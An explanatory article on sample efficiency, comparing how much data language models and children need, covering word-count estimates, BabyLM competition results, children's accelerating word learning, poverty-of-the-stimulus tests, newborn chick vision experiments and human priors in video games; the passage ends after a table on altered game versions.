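# Sample Efficiency in Machines and People, and How Abstraction Helps Learning Transfer to New Tasks

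## What is sample efficiency, and how large is the gap between models and people?

Sample efficiency describes how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In statistics and machine learning, a "sample" is one example or one step of experience, and "data efficiency" means the same thing as sample efficiency. A program that learns to recognise handwritten digits from a hundred examples is more sample-efficient than one that needs ten thousand to do as well. The idea also applies to people and animals, and much of the current interest in it comes from comparing them with today's AI. A twelve-year-old speaks fluently after hearing roughly 100 million words, while companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on tens of trillions.

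Researchers disagree about how to interpret this gap. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes believes that the brain learns from far less data than any existing deep-learning algorithm would need, and that a better kind of algorithm has yet to be found. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, written partly to rebut him, argues that most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things, since a child has eyes, ears and an evolved brain, while a network starts from random numbers and learns from text. Making progress on this dispute requires being precise about what to count and when to start counting.

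### Two learning curves

The definition is easiest to see on a chart. Put the amount of data on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical one, and draw a curve for each learner. Then pick a level of performance, p, and read off how much data each learner had taken in when its curve first reached p. If learner A needed n_A(p) examples and learner B needed n_B(p), the gap is

R(p) = n_A(p) / n_B(p)

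and B is R(p) times as sample-efficient as A at that level. It may be a different number at another level. Two curves can run together for a while and then part, or cross. And if A's curve flattens out below p, no amount of data gets A there and the ratio does not exist.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks the score of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, on a grammar test during training. Guessing scores about 0.5 on this test. The model started at 0.484 and finished at 0.744, after about 300 billion tokens. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, on average a bit shorter than a word; the paper assumes 1.3 tokens per word.) A larger model of the same family finished at 0.805. One could therefore compare how much data the two models needed to reach 0.7, but not 0.8, because the smaller model didn't reach that score in that run.

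Plotting a child on the same chart would require the child's scores on the same test at several ages and a count of the words the child had heard by each age. Almost no one has both. *Reading Without a Reader* compares the model's 300 billion tokens with a child's 100 million words, finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and calls the comparison illustrative. Nearly all well-known estimates of the gap likewise compare how much data two learners received without clearly specifying the level of performance.

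### Some terms

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across a huge and varied body of text, without aiming at any particular task. The training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) to reduce its prediction errors. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples or with rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, turned its pretrained model into separate experts for mathematics, coding and other domains. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each expert learned first from high-quality examples and then by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good results. The company then trained one model to imitate all the experts.

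In ordinary use, a model's weights no longer change, but it can still learn a task from examples or instructions in its input. This is called in-context learning. For example, after seeing a new notation used once, a current model will often use it correctly from then on.

A prior is whatever a learner assumes or knows before it sees the data. It may come from evolution, an engineer, or the learner's own past. Priors save data because they rule out possibilities before the first example arrives. One way to get useful priors is through abstraction. An abstraction is a description that keeps what many situations share and drops the details that do not matter to the task. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun gives the example of the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and amount, without using the position and speed of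 each molecule. Transfer is the use of something learned on one task to do or learn another. LeCun describes pretraining this way, saying that a laboratory with little data of its own can start from a good position by adapting a general model that has already learned from other people's data.

### Three comparisons that people run together

Lifetime data is everything a learner has taken in since it began to learn, which means from childhood onwards for a person, and pretraining and everything after it for a model. Comparing a person's hundred million words with a model's forty trillion tokens is a comparison of lifetime data.

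Another comparison is between a network that learns a single task from scratch, starting with random weights, and a person who learns the same task with a lifetime of experience. The usual example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated about 18 years' worth of human games, then played against copies of itself for what the LessWrong essay calculates as 13,300 years of game time before reaching the top human league. A person can become competitive in well under a year, but already knows what soldiers and maps are and to avoid gunfire. AlphaStar dates from 2019, and some newer systems learn from far less play. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, also learned from scratch and beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

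New-task data is the data a learner needs for one more task after all its earlier learning. A programmer learning a second programming language needs some, as does a pretrained model that a company wants to teach a new office skill. This comparison matters most in practice because it concerns the cost of teaching each further skill, but it also has the fewest clean measurements.

Comparisons are misleading when they set one learner's data for a new task against another's lifetime data. A common example contrasts the twenty hours a teenager takes to learn to drive with the billions of miles of data that car companies collect. The twenty hours cover only the new task, while the billions of miles are the machine's lifetime data. Twenty hours is therefore the wrong figure for measuring the gap in driving, though the gap may well be large even in a corrected comparison.

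### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019) incorporated these worries into his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to the priors it started with, its experience, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

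Skill by itself does not count, because a developer can buy it. Give a chess program enough hand-written chess knowledge, or enough games, and it will play superbly while showing very little about its ability to learn anything else. Chollet's formal version keeps the two apart by splitting every learner in half. There is the "intelligent system", which learns, and there is the "skill program" that it produces, which performs the task. For a game-playing network the first is the training procedure and the second is the finished network with its weights frozen. On this scheme, the praise for a model's exam results goes to the skill program. Sample efficiency is a property of the other half. (Current language models blur the line somewhat, since a frozen model also learns in context.)

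Chollet's definition allows learners to have priors. He takes the "no free lunch" theorem to mean that a learner must make assumptions about data to learn from it. He thinks people learn quickly because they are born with assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. In his view, a fair test should state which priors it presumes and give no advantage to a system with more of them.

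One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to acquiring skills efficiently, though he grants that this efficiency is one of its manifestations. Chollet himself says he is not offering the one true definition. The disagreement hardly matters here, because any comparison of how a child and a machine learn has to account for priors and experience, whether or not we call the result intelligence.

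### Counting words

Stanford psychologist Michael C. Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three. The tenfold spread reflects real differences between homes that persist over time. His earlier article, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), gives ranges of 6 million to 60 million words by age five, and 30 million to 200 million by age twenty from speech alone. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, so a literate twenty-year-old might reach 400 million.

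Other estimates fall inside this band. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, started from 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million over twelve years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that they rounded this up to a budget of 100 million. Later writers often attach the same figure to age thirteen, though *Reading Without a Reader* gives a range of 50 to 200 million by that age. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, and gets about 200 million by adulthood. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million for the average person of college age. A reasonable figure for an adult is therefore 200 to 400 million, and no one's argument depends on where in that range the true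 number falls.

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 language models on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, and DeepSeek reports pretraining its V4 models on more than 32 trillion. These figures all come from open models, whose weights anyone can download, because the companies with the strongest closed models do not publish their token counts. Patel guesses that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

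*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 models and model families. Of the 27 released with open weights but little else, 23 had a stated training data size, but only two had an adequate breakdown by language and none had one by subject. An outsider can therefore learn that a model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many were the kind of English a child might hear and how many were code or other languages.

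At 1.3 tokens per word, 15 to 40 trillion tokens is about 12 to 31 trillion words. Dividing these word counts by the human figures gives the following ratios.

| Person | Words taken in | Ratio for a 15-trillion-token model | Ratio for a 40-trillion-token model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1.9 million | 5.1 million |
| Three-year-old, upper bound | 40 million | 290,000 | 770,000 |
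| Twelve- or thirteen-year-old | 100 million | 115,000 | 310,000 |
| Adult, on Patel's estimate | 200 million | 58,000 | 150,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 29,000 | 77,000 |

Patel describes the gap as close to a million-fold. Given his figure of 200 million words for a person, that ratio requires a model at the very top of his range, trained on around 200 trillion tokens. For open models, the ratio to an adult's data is more like a hundred thousand. Frank's 2023 article put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, which was right for the models of that time (GPT-3 had trained on 500 billion tokens). The gap in lifetime data has since widened by roughly another order of magnitude because training sets have grown.

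The table records how much data each learner received, not how much each needed to reach the same level, so it doesn't measure sample efficiency. A model that has read 40 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages, program, and answer questions about tax law. That is far beyond any twelve-year-old, and we can't assume the model needed all 40 trillion tokens to match a twelve-year-old's English. Text has been abundant, so developers have had little reason to use less of it.

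The 100 million words in the human column are also more than a person needs for much of what makes people impressive. Frank points out that a child who hears a tenth as much speech as another will still learn the rules of a new board game at school. To fix the level of performance properly, researchers need to train models on as much data as a child gets and then test them, which is the purpose of the BabyLM competition.

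### Counting what the senses take in

Words are only a small part of the information a child receives. A toddler who hears "cup" is usually looking at one, and has probably handled cups before. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns that comparing human and model token counts may be misleading, because people encounter language in a rich setting while a text-only model receives only the text.

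LeCun (2024) made the best-known attempt to count the rest in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres in total, each carrying about 10 bytes a second. At that rate, the child has received 1.1 × 10^15 bytes through the eyes, or about a petabyte (a million gigabytes). A language model of the day had trained on about 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child had received about fifty times as much data. In an interview from the same month, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argued that most of what people know comes from observing and handling the world, not from language.

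LeCun has since cut the estimate by a factor of ten. The slides of LeCun (2025) use 1 byte a second per fibre, which gives 1.1 × 10^14 bytes for the child. The model's total had risen to 3 × 10^13 tokens at 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, repeats both figures and adds that a person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through the text. The slide still concludes that the four-year-old "has seen more data than an LLM", which is true on these numbers. But the ratio has fallen from fifty to about 1.2, which is too close to one to support much of an argument when the inputs are so rough.

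The appendix to the LessWrong essay has a more careful version, which runs to age twelve. It starts from a 2006 study by Koch and colleagues, who measured how much information the output cells of a guinea pig's retina transmit while the eye views natural scenes. Scaled up to a human eye, which has about a million fibres, the result is about 10 bits a second per fibre. Because two eyes see mostly the same thing, the appendix adds 20 per cent for the second eye instead of doubling the total, which gives 12 million bits a second. Over 200 million waking seconds, the child receives 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or about 300 terabytes. That is about four times the size of the largest open text corpus, which has 40 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or about 80 terabytes.

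This factor changes easily with the assumptions behind it. Text compresses well, and if a token carries only about 4 bits of information, the corpus shrinks to 20 terabytes and the child's lead grows to a factor of fifteen. Vision also compresses, which would reduce the lead. A child may look at the same kitchen wall for an hour, and the 300 terabytes include all of it. The author concedes that the estimate doesn't account for redundancy over such long stretches. A commenter on the essay cites a figure that would increase the lead, a billion bits a second for all the senses together, which is about eighty times the rate the author uses for the eyes. That figure probably counts signals before the sense organs have compressed them.

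The comparison depends on the unit. Patel also tries to include the senses, but he counts in tokens and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions from birth to adulthood. At 100 billion, the open models have had 150 to 400 times as many tokens as the person. The LessWrong author thinks a proper count would show that a child receives at least as many tokens as the models. They cannot both be right, and neither shows how many tokens an hour of seeing is worth. There may be no good answer, because engineers chose the token as a unit for text, and the number of tokens in a video depends on how finely someone divides it.

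### People born blind or deaf

Even if children do receive more data than models, Patel and Byrnes both argue that this doesn't explain why children learn language and everything else so quickly, because people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes adds that deafblind people are too, except at tasks that directly require a missing sense.

The strength of this argument depends on how much sensory data is lost. Byrnes recalls that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5 per cent, though he says that he did not check and that the method of counting is controversial. If he is right, the 300 terabytes of the sighted twelve-year-old fall to 3 terabytes or less for a blind one. The model's 80 terabytes of text, about a quarter of the sighted child's total, would be more than 25 times the blind child's. If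 losing 99 per cent of the data does not noticeably reduce general intelligence, it would be very hard to maintain that people are clever because they take in so much data.

The LessWrong author, however, guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body might together supply as much data as vision. On that guess, a blind child keeps half the data, and the argument is much weaker. Nobody in the exchange has settled which estimate is closer. Byrnes's figure seems more plausible for raw volume, since so much sensory data is visual by any ordinary estimate, but a percentage recalled from memory is weak support for such a large conclusion.

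Even if the argument is right, it concerns the quantity of sensory data and has little bearing on the kind. A blind child still handles objects, bumps into furniture, hears where a voice comes from and learns what happens when a cup falls off a table. That may be a few terabytes of exceptionally useful data. No person has ever grown up on text alone, so there is no human case that shows whether a learner could do without the physical world. The argument is also about people's eventual abilities, whereas sample efficiency in the strict sense is about how many examples they need to get there. Neither Patel nor Byrnes offers evidence on whether a blind child needs more examples than a sighted one, for some concepts or for most.

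Patel also makes this argument about deaf people who communicate by signing and reading. He says they take in far less than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. This version seems weaker because he gives no count, and an estimate of words *heard* would miss the language that a deaf child of signing parents sees all day. His conclusion doesn't depend on it, since Frank's lower bound already shows that hearing children manage with a fraction of the usual amount.

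Byrnes also raises an objection that applies to most published versions of the sensory comparison, including his opponent's. If the comparison counts the images a child sees, it should also count the images a model trains on. Many current models train on pictures and video as well as text, but the 80-terabyte figure excludes the pictures and video. Byrnes does not know how much they would add, but he guesses a lot.

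### Why one ratio cannot describe the gap

Defensible estimates of the gap range from 5 million to one against the machine, through 150 to one on Patel's sensory tokens, to four to one in the machine's favour on bytes. For a new notation in the prompt, where a person and a pretrained model may both need a single example, the ratio is about one. More careful counting would narrow some of these estimates but would not produce a single figure, because R(p) depends on the starting point, the unit and the level of performance.

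The level of performance is the hardest of these to determine because children and models rarely take the same test. Frank notes that researchers give models complicated reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. A ratio of data means little if "can reason about a new task" refers to a child playing a board game with an adult's help and a model solving a page of logic puzzles.

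The ratio also changes as learning goes on. In his 2026 paper, Frank finds that children need fewer exposures to learn each new word as they grow, while the language models he trained on speech to children show no such acceleration. If that is right, the gap at a vocabulary of fifty words differs from the gap at five thousand.

Which ratio to use depends on the question. Lifetime data is the relevant measure for someone worried that the world will run out of text, and there the gap is enormous and has grown. New-task data matters more for someone asking whether an AI system could take over a job that changes every month, since the developer has already trained the model on its trillions of tokens. Neither ratio alone can settle whether brains have a better way of learning, which is the question that divides Byrnes from his critic. That requires giving a child and a model the same amount of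 data and then the same test.

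## What happens when a model gets only as much data as a child or a young animal?

Since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM competition have trained language models from scratch on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and the organisers have tested what the models learned. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which keeps both limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. The standard English text roughly imitates the language a child encounters. In the 2025 version, 29 million of the 100 million words came from conversations with children, and most of the rest came from children's stories, film subtitles and the simplified edition of Wikipedia.

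Since 2025 the rules have also limited training to about ten passes over the data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that extra passes had raised scores the year before, which favoured teams with more computers. The limit also brings training closer to a child's experience, since no child hears the same conversation a hundred times.

Most tests give the model two sentences that differ in one respect and check whether it assigns the better one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. On BLiMP, the main grammar test, some of the 2025 entries trained on 100 million words roughly matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens.

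The models do much worse on tests of what sentences are about. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes an entry in this year's 100-million-word track that learns how to split words into pieces while it trains. The model scored 78 per cent on BLiMP, but only 55 per cent on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the highest EWoK score in that track was just under 60 per cent. In the 10-million-word track, ten leading entries scored between 36 and 41 per cent on a test of physical common sense where guessing would score 37.5.

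Models at this scale also lack robust in-context learning, a skill that current large models rely on. The organisers concluded this when they considered replacing some tests with prompts. They cite earlier work that found the internal circuits for in-context learning forming only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the larger BabyLM budget.

### What has helped in the competition

The best entries in 2025 changed the model's architecture or its training task. One winner in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its training program kept hiding the words that were hardest for the model to predict. A winner in the 100-million-word track was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text after varying amounts of it have been hidden. Neither was a large advance, and in the larger track no entry beat the strongest baseline, the organisers' retrained version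 of GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in gaps, and it averaged 63 on the language tasks, against 58 for the diffusion model.

This year's results show modest progress too. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the top score in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. Their AI system, Qiushi Engine, did the research itself, from reading the literature to designing and running the experiments. It added compact restatements of passages to the training text, and later hid more of the nearby words so that the model had to draw on earlier parts of the passage. The resulting model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 37.38 for the organisers' plain GPT-2 model on the same leaderboard (*Looped GPT-BERT*, 2026). It improved on GPT-2 with the same number of words, but still scored near chance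 on physical common sense.

Many teams have tried a curriculum, which presents easy material before hard material. It was again the most common approach in 2025, but it did not produce the best entries. This year's results are slightly more favourable. The best 10-million-word entry from outside the Qiushi team, at 41.80, has "curriculum" in its name. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, a curriculum slightly lowered one model's accuracy on BLiMP but raised its score by 8.5 points on a supplementary test that includes questions and dialogue. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that a small curriculum-trained model was among the top submissions to a separate competition. A good ordering may therefore help with particular skills, but nothing so far suggests that it could explain a difference of several orders of magnitude.

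Children also talk back, and adults respond. To imitate this, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, had a small model write stories and a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, rate them for readability, coherence and creativity. They used the ratings as a reward to train the small model. After 90 million words of ordinary training and 1 million words of this interaction, it earned higher ratings than a model with 500 million words of ordinary training, so the interaction helped about as much as 410 million more words of ordinary training.

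This result is encouraging, but the word budget leaves out some of what went into it. The budget counts only the words the student received, not the 331,200 stories it wrote during training. The judge had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and some of what it had learned reached the student through the ratings. The judge also scored the final stories, so part of the gain may come from the student fitting that judge's scoring. Most of the standard test scores barely moved, though the student's score for keeping track of objects, which a coherent story requires, rose from 30 to 33 per cent. Feedback didn't improve the scores of a model that had read only 20 million words. Its stories became longer but still scored almost zero.

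### Children's word learning speeds up

A final test score does not show whether two learners reached it in the same way. Frank compared the shapes of children's and language models' learning curves and found what may be the clearest difference yet between the two.

His data on children are checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. He used repeated reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, from five datasets, three in American English and one each in Norwegian and Japanese. Most earlier theories treat each word as a bucket and each hearing of the word as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Frank's version lets the drops change size as the child grows. For a child of age t months, it says

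log-odds of saying word j = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log H − δ_j

Here δ_j is the difficulty of the word, ξ is how efficiently this child learns, and H is a constant for the waking hours in a month. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The important number is the exponent κ (kappa). It multiplies the logarithm of age, so the odds grow in proportion to t^κ.

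With κ = 1, the drops stay the same size, and a child who has listened 10 per cent longer has 10 per cent better odds of saying a given word. With κ = 11, the same extra listening multiplies the odds by 1.1^11, or about 2.9. If a 20-month-old has a 25 per cent chance of saying a word, the chance two months later is 27 per cent with κ = 1 and 49 per cent with κ = 11.

Frank's estimates of κ for the five datasets range from 10.6 to 13.3. Individual children vary a lot, but in the fitted distribution 99.5 per cent of them have a κ above 1. A model with constant returns, where κ is fixed at 1, fits the checklists badly. To account for the words children learn early, it has to spread the rest so widely that it predicts children would learn some words on a toddler's checklist at the age of 21.

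The exponent also implies how much each exposure to a word counts at different ages. If evidence grows as t^κ while the child hears speech at a steady rate, each new hearing must count in proportion to t^(κ − 1). At κ = 11, hearing a word at 36 months counts 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much as hearing it at 18 months. Taken literally, this means that a child who needs a thousand hearings to learn a word at 18 months would need about one at 36 months. Frank gives examples of this size. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

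For the comparison, Frank trained models with GPT-2's older, fairly small design on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. He measured how improbable each word was under each model as training went on, and fitted a curve whose slope is in the same units as κ. The slopes clustered around 1.

These models went over the same text many times, which is not how a child gathers experience. So Frank also trained 180 separate models on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words to 24 million, and found no acceleration there either. He had used one kind of curve for children and another for models, but the difference remained when he fitted the models' curve to the checklists. Two of the English datasets then gave typical values of 8 and 10, far above 1.

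The models instead followed the usual scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data. On these conversations, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the error that more data could still remove. That share stayed the same as the data grew, whereas the corresponding share for children rises with age.

The cause of this acceleration is less clear. Children's memory and processing speed improve over these years, and they use the language they already know to work out new words, which is a form of learning to learn. Frank thinks changes in the amount of speech they hear are an unlikely cause, because the number of words per hour in four sets of home recordings hardly changed with the child's age.

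He cautions that the result comes from fitting curves to observations, and that no experiment has shown that changing the supposed cause makes the acceleration disappear. Parents report what a child says, so the checklists partly measure talkativeness. This may affect the size of κ a good deal. A child who has understood "spoon" since her first birthday but only now manages to pronounce it will seem to have learned it suddenly. A model doesn't have to learn pronunciation, and the test of surprise doesn't require it to produce anything.

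The result also covers only one standard design at a small scale. Large models can use a new word after seeing it once in a prompt, but they acquire this ability only after training on far more text than any child hears. Models and children may therefore differ in when they become quick learners, as well as in whether they do.

### Training on one child's home

A mixture of subtitles and encyclopedia articles differs from what any particular child hears. The BabyView project has recorded children's everyday lives with head-mounted cameras. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained language models on its transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, with one model for each family and others for combinations of families.

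Models trained on more data did better on grammar. On Zorro, a grammar test with a simple vocabulary, GPT-2 models trained on one family's data scored 55 per cent on average, and a model trained on data from all 20 families scored 67. Meaning was harder to learn. On a test of whether a new kind of thing inherits the properties of its category, the scores were 50.1 and 50.5 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Scores on a test of world knowledge also stayed at chance. The correlation between the models' word-similarity scores and people's rose from 0.05 to 0.15, which is still very weak.

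These amounts of text are tiny even compared with what a child hears. At Frank's average rate of 561,000 words a month, the largest family's roughly 725,000 tokens amount to little more than a month of listening, and all 20 families together supply about five months. A five-month-old isn't expected to know which animals have fur, so it is unsurprising that knowledge stayed flat. The difference in slope is more relevant to the gap, since grammar had begun to rise on the same data.

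That difference makes sense because speech to children seldom spells out what both speaker and child can see, so the transcripts leave it out. Much of grammar is visible in the order and endings of words. But when a parent says "put it in there", the child can see what "it" is and where "there" is, while the model gets only the four words. Results from text-only models therefore don't show that a child's experience contains too little information to learn about the world.

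In an October follow-up on how much homes differ, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained 144 models on 100,000 words each from 16 children. For all 16 children, the models predicted new passages of speech from the child's own home better than speech from other homes. About 95 per cent of this advantage came from words missing from the tested model's training text, such as rare objects and possibly family names, though these made up only 6 per cent of the words tested. Mixing speech from more children while keeping the total length the same improved prediction for the whole group but had no clear effect on grammar. At this scale, the choice of home mostly determines which words are in a model's training text, and there is little sign that speech from some homes leads to better grammar than speech from others.

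### Rules that children rarely hear demonstrated

Average grammar scores may hide the cases that linguists care about most. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children learn some rules from so little relevant evidence that they must be born with some of the knowledge they need. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus. For example, to turn "the dog that is barking will bite" into a question, a speaker moves "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. A child who moved the first auxiliary instead would say "is the dog that barking will bite?" Sentences that show which rule is correct are very rare in speech to children, but children learn the correct rule anyway.

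In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) built a test for four such phenomena and trained models on 10 to 100 million words of child-appropriate text. They filtered the smaller training sets to remove every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules. Any model that still learned the rules must have inferred them from indirect evidence.

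After training on 10 million words, the standard transformer (GPT-2 again) scored above chance on all four. This is evidence against the strongest form of Chomsky's argument, because the network starts with no built-in grammar. But the margin was sometimes very small, and more data helped unevenly. The table lists its scores beside those from older studies of children.

| Rule | Model, 10 million words | Model, 100 million words | Younger children | Older children |
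|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding: who "himself" or "herself" can refer to | 53% | 73% | 58% (age 4 to 4½) | 89% (age 6 to 6½) |
| Question formation | 56% | 52% | 38% (age 3 to 4½) | 80% (age 4½ to just under 6) |
| Islands: phrases from which a question word cannot move | 68% | 82% | 55–67% (age 3 to 4) | 78–93% (age 4 to 5) |

The gap between the model and children is clearest on binding, the rules for what words like "himself" can refer to. English speakers know that "the boy said the girl likes himself" is wrong, because "himself" can't refer to the boy here. The model reportedly levelled off at about 75 per cent with 100 million words, as many as a twelve-year-old has heard. Children reach nearly 90 per cent by six, on perhaps half as many. On questions, the model at 100 million words was no better than guessing. It did much better on islands, where it scored within the range for older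 children, and it reached 92 per cent on the rule for when "want to" can become "wanna".

The paper warns against comparing the percentages directly, because the children produced sentences or acted them out with toys, while the model only had to assign a higher probability to one of two written sentences. A four-year-old may know a rule and still lose track of a complicated instruction, so some of the younger children's scores probably understate what they knew. Comparing trends is safer, and the children improve faster than the model on binding and questions.

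Models do eventually reach this level with enough data. GPT-5.4 scored above 90 per cent in every category. The original GPT-2 has the same architecture as the small models and trained on 40 gigabytes of text. It scored 79 per cent on questions but only 78 per cent on binding. A model of that size needs more than hundreds of times the text a six-year-old has heard to reach this level on binding.

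The same study also tested changes meant to help the models learn. One model practised on nested brackets before it saw any English. Another was trained to direct its attention along the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a third began with a short memory that lengthened over time, as a child's does. These changes raised scores on general grammar tests, but on the four difficult rules each helped in some cases and not in others. The experiments have therefore not identified the useful bias that children may have.

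### When the data is what the eyes see

The language models described so far all learned from text, and adding pictures has proved hard at this scale. In BabyLM's 2025 round, the only entry in the track for text and images scored 27 on the vision tests, against about 49 for the organisers' own models. The organisers suspect the track's design was partly to blame. The track also used captioned images from collections, which are very different from what a toddler sees.

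In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, together with the words spoken at the time. The network learned to match the images with the words. Given a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It did much worse with pictures of objects on plain backgrounds. The result shows that a general learning method can connect some words to things using a small part of one child's experience, but not that the network matched the child, who did not take the test and had far more experience than the camera recorded.

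Researchers can control nearly everything a newborn animal has ever seen. Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks from hatching in chambers where the only object is a virtual one on a screen, turning through a limited range of angles. The chicks later recognise it from angles they have never seen. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built the chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what a chick moving through it would see, and trained networks on those images. The networks also recognised the object from new angles. The researchers found that the networks needed no more data than the chicks on this task.

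The same laboratory later got the opposite result. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* (2024), Manju Garimella and colleagues showed chicks one object against one background and then changed the background. The chicks still recognised the object, but simulated chicks controlled by various learning algorithms and raised in a virtual copy of the chamber did not.

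Two differences between the experiments probably explain the conflict. The later task was harder, because a learner that has only ever seen an object in front of one background has no example to show where the object ends. A network can do well in training by treating the object and background as a single pattern, but it then fails when the background changes. This problem doesn't arise when the object is only turned to a new angle. The experiments also measured success differently. In the 2023 study, researchers used labelled examples to train a simple classifier to read the object's identity from the network's internal activity. The simulated chicks of 2024, like real chicks, got no labels and had to act on what they knew by walking towards the right screen. A network can contain information that it can't use, so a test that extracts the information with outside help will tend to find a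 smaller gap between networks and chicks.

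## How much of human speed comes from knowledge people already have?

The chicks in Justin Wood's laboratory had seen nothing before their experiment began, so any head start they had was inborn. People rarely learn anything without prior experience. An adult who starts a new video game has spent decades handling objects and watching other people pursue goals, and has probably played other games. One view is that people learn new things fast because they have already done most of the learning.

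*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) bases a research programme on this idea. One example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network, learned the game by trial and error from the screen and the score. After 924 hours of play, it reached less than a tenth of the level of a professional gamer who had played for about two hours. Two of the researchers beat the professional's average score after watching two minutes of expert play and practising for 15 to 20 minutes.

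A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the network started from scratch and the people did not. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They wanted machines to start with the kind of knowledge that infants show early on. This includes intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects are solid and continue to exist, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that others have goals and beliefs. Someone watching a stranger play a game can guess that the figure on the screen has a goal, and can tell which objects are harmful from what it avoids. The paper leaves open whether babies are born with this knowledge or learn it.

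Part of the 2016 gap between DQN and people came from DQN's algorithm rather than its lack of prior knowledge. World-model agents such as EfficientZero V2 also start from random weights but need far less play.

### Taking the knowledge away

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a game by making versions in which players couldn't use some of that knowledge. In the game, a figure climbs platforms and ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink blob, fetches a key and reaches a door. The players knew the controls but not the goal. Most versions changed only the graphics and kept the same layout, rules and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

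| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space patterned like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Patterned space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
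| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues masked together | 20 minutes | 40 |

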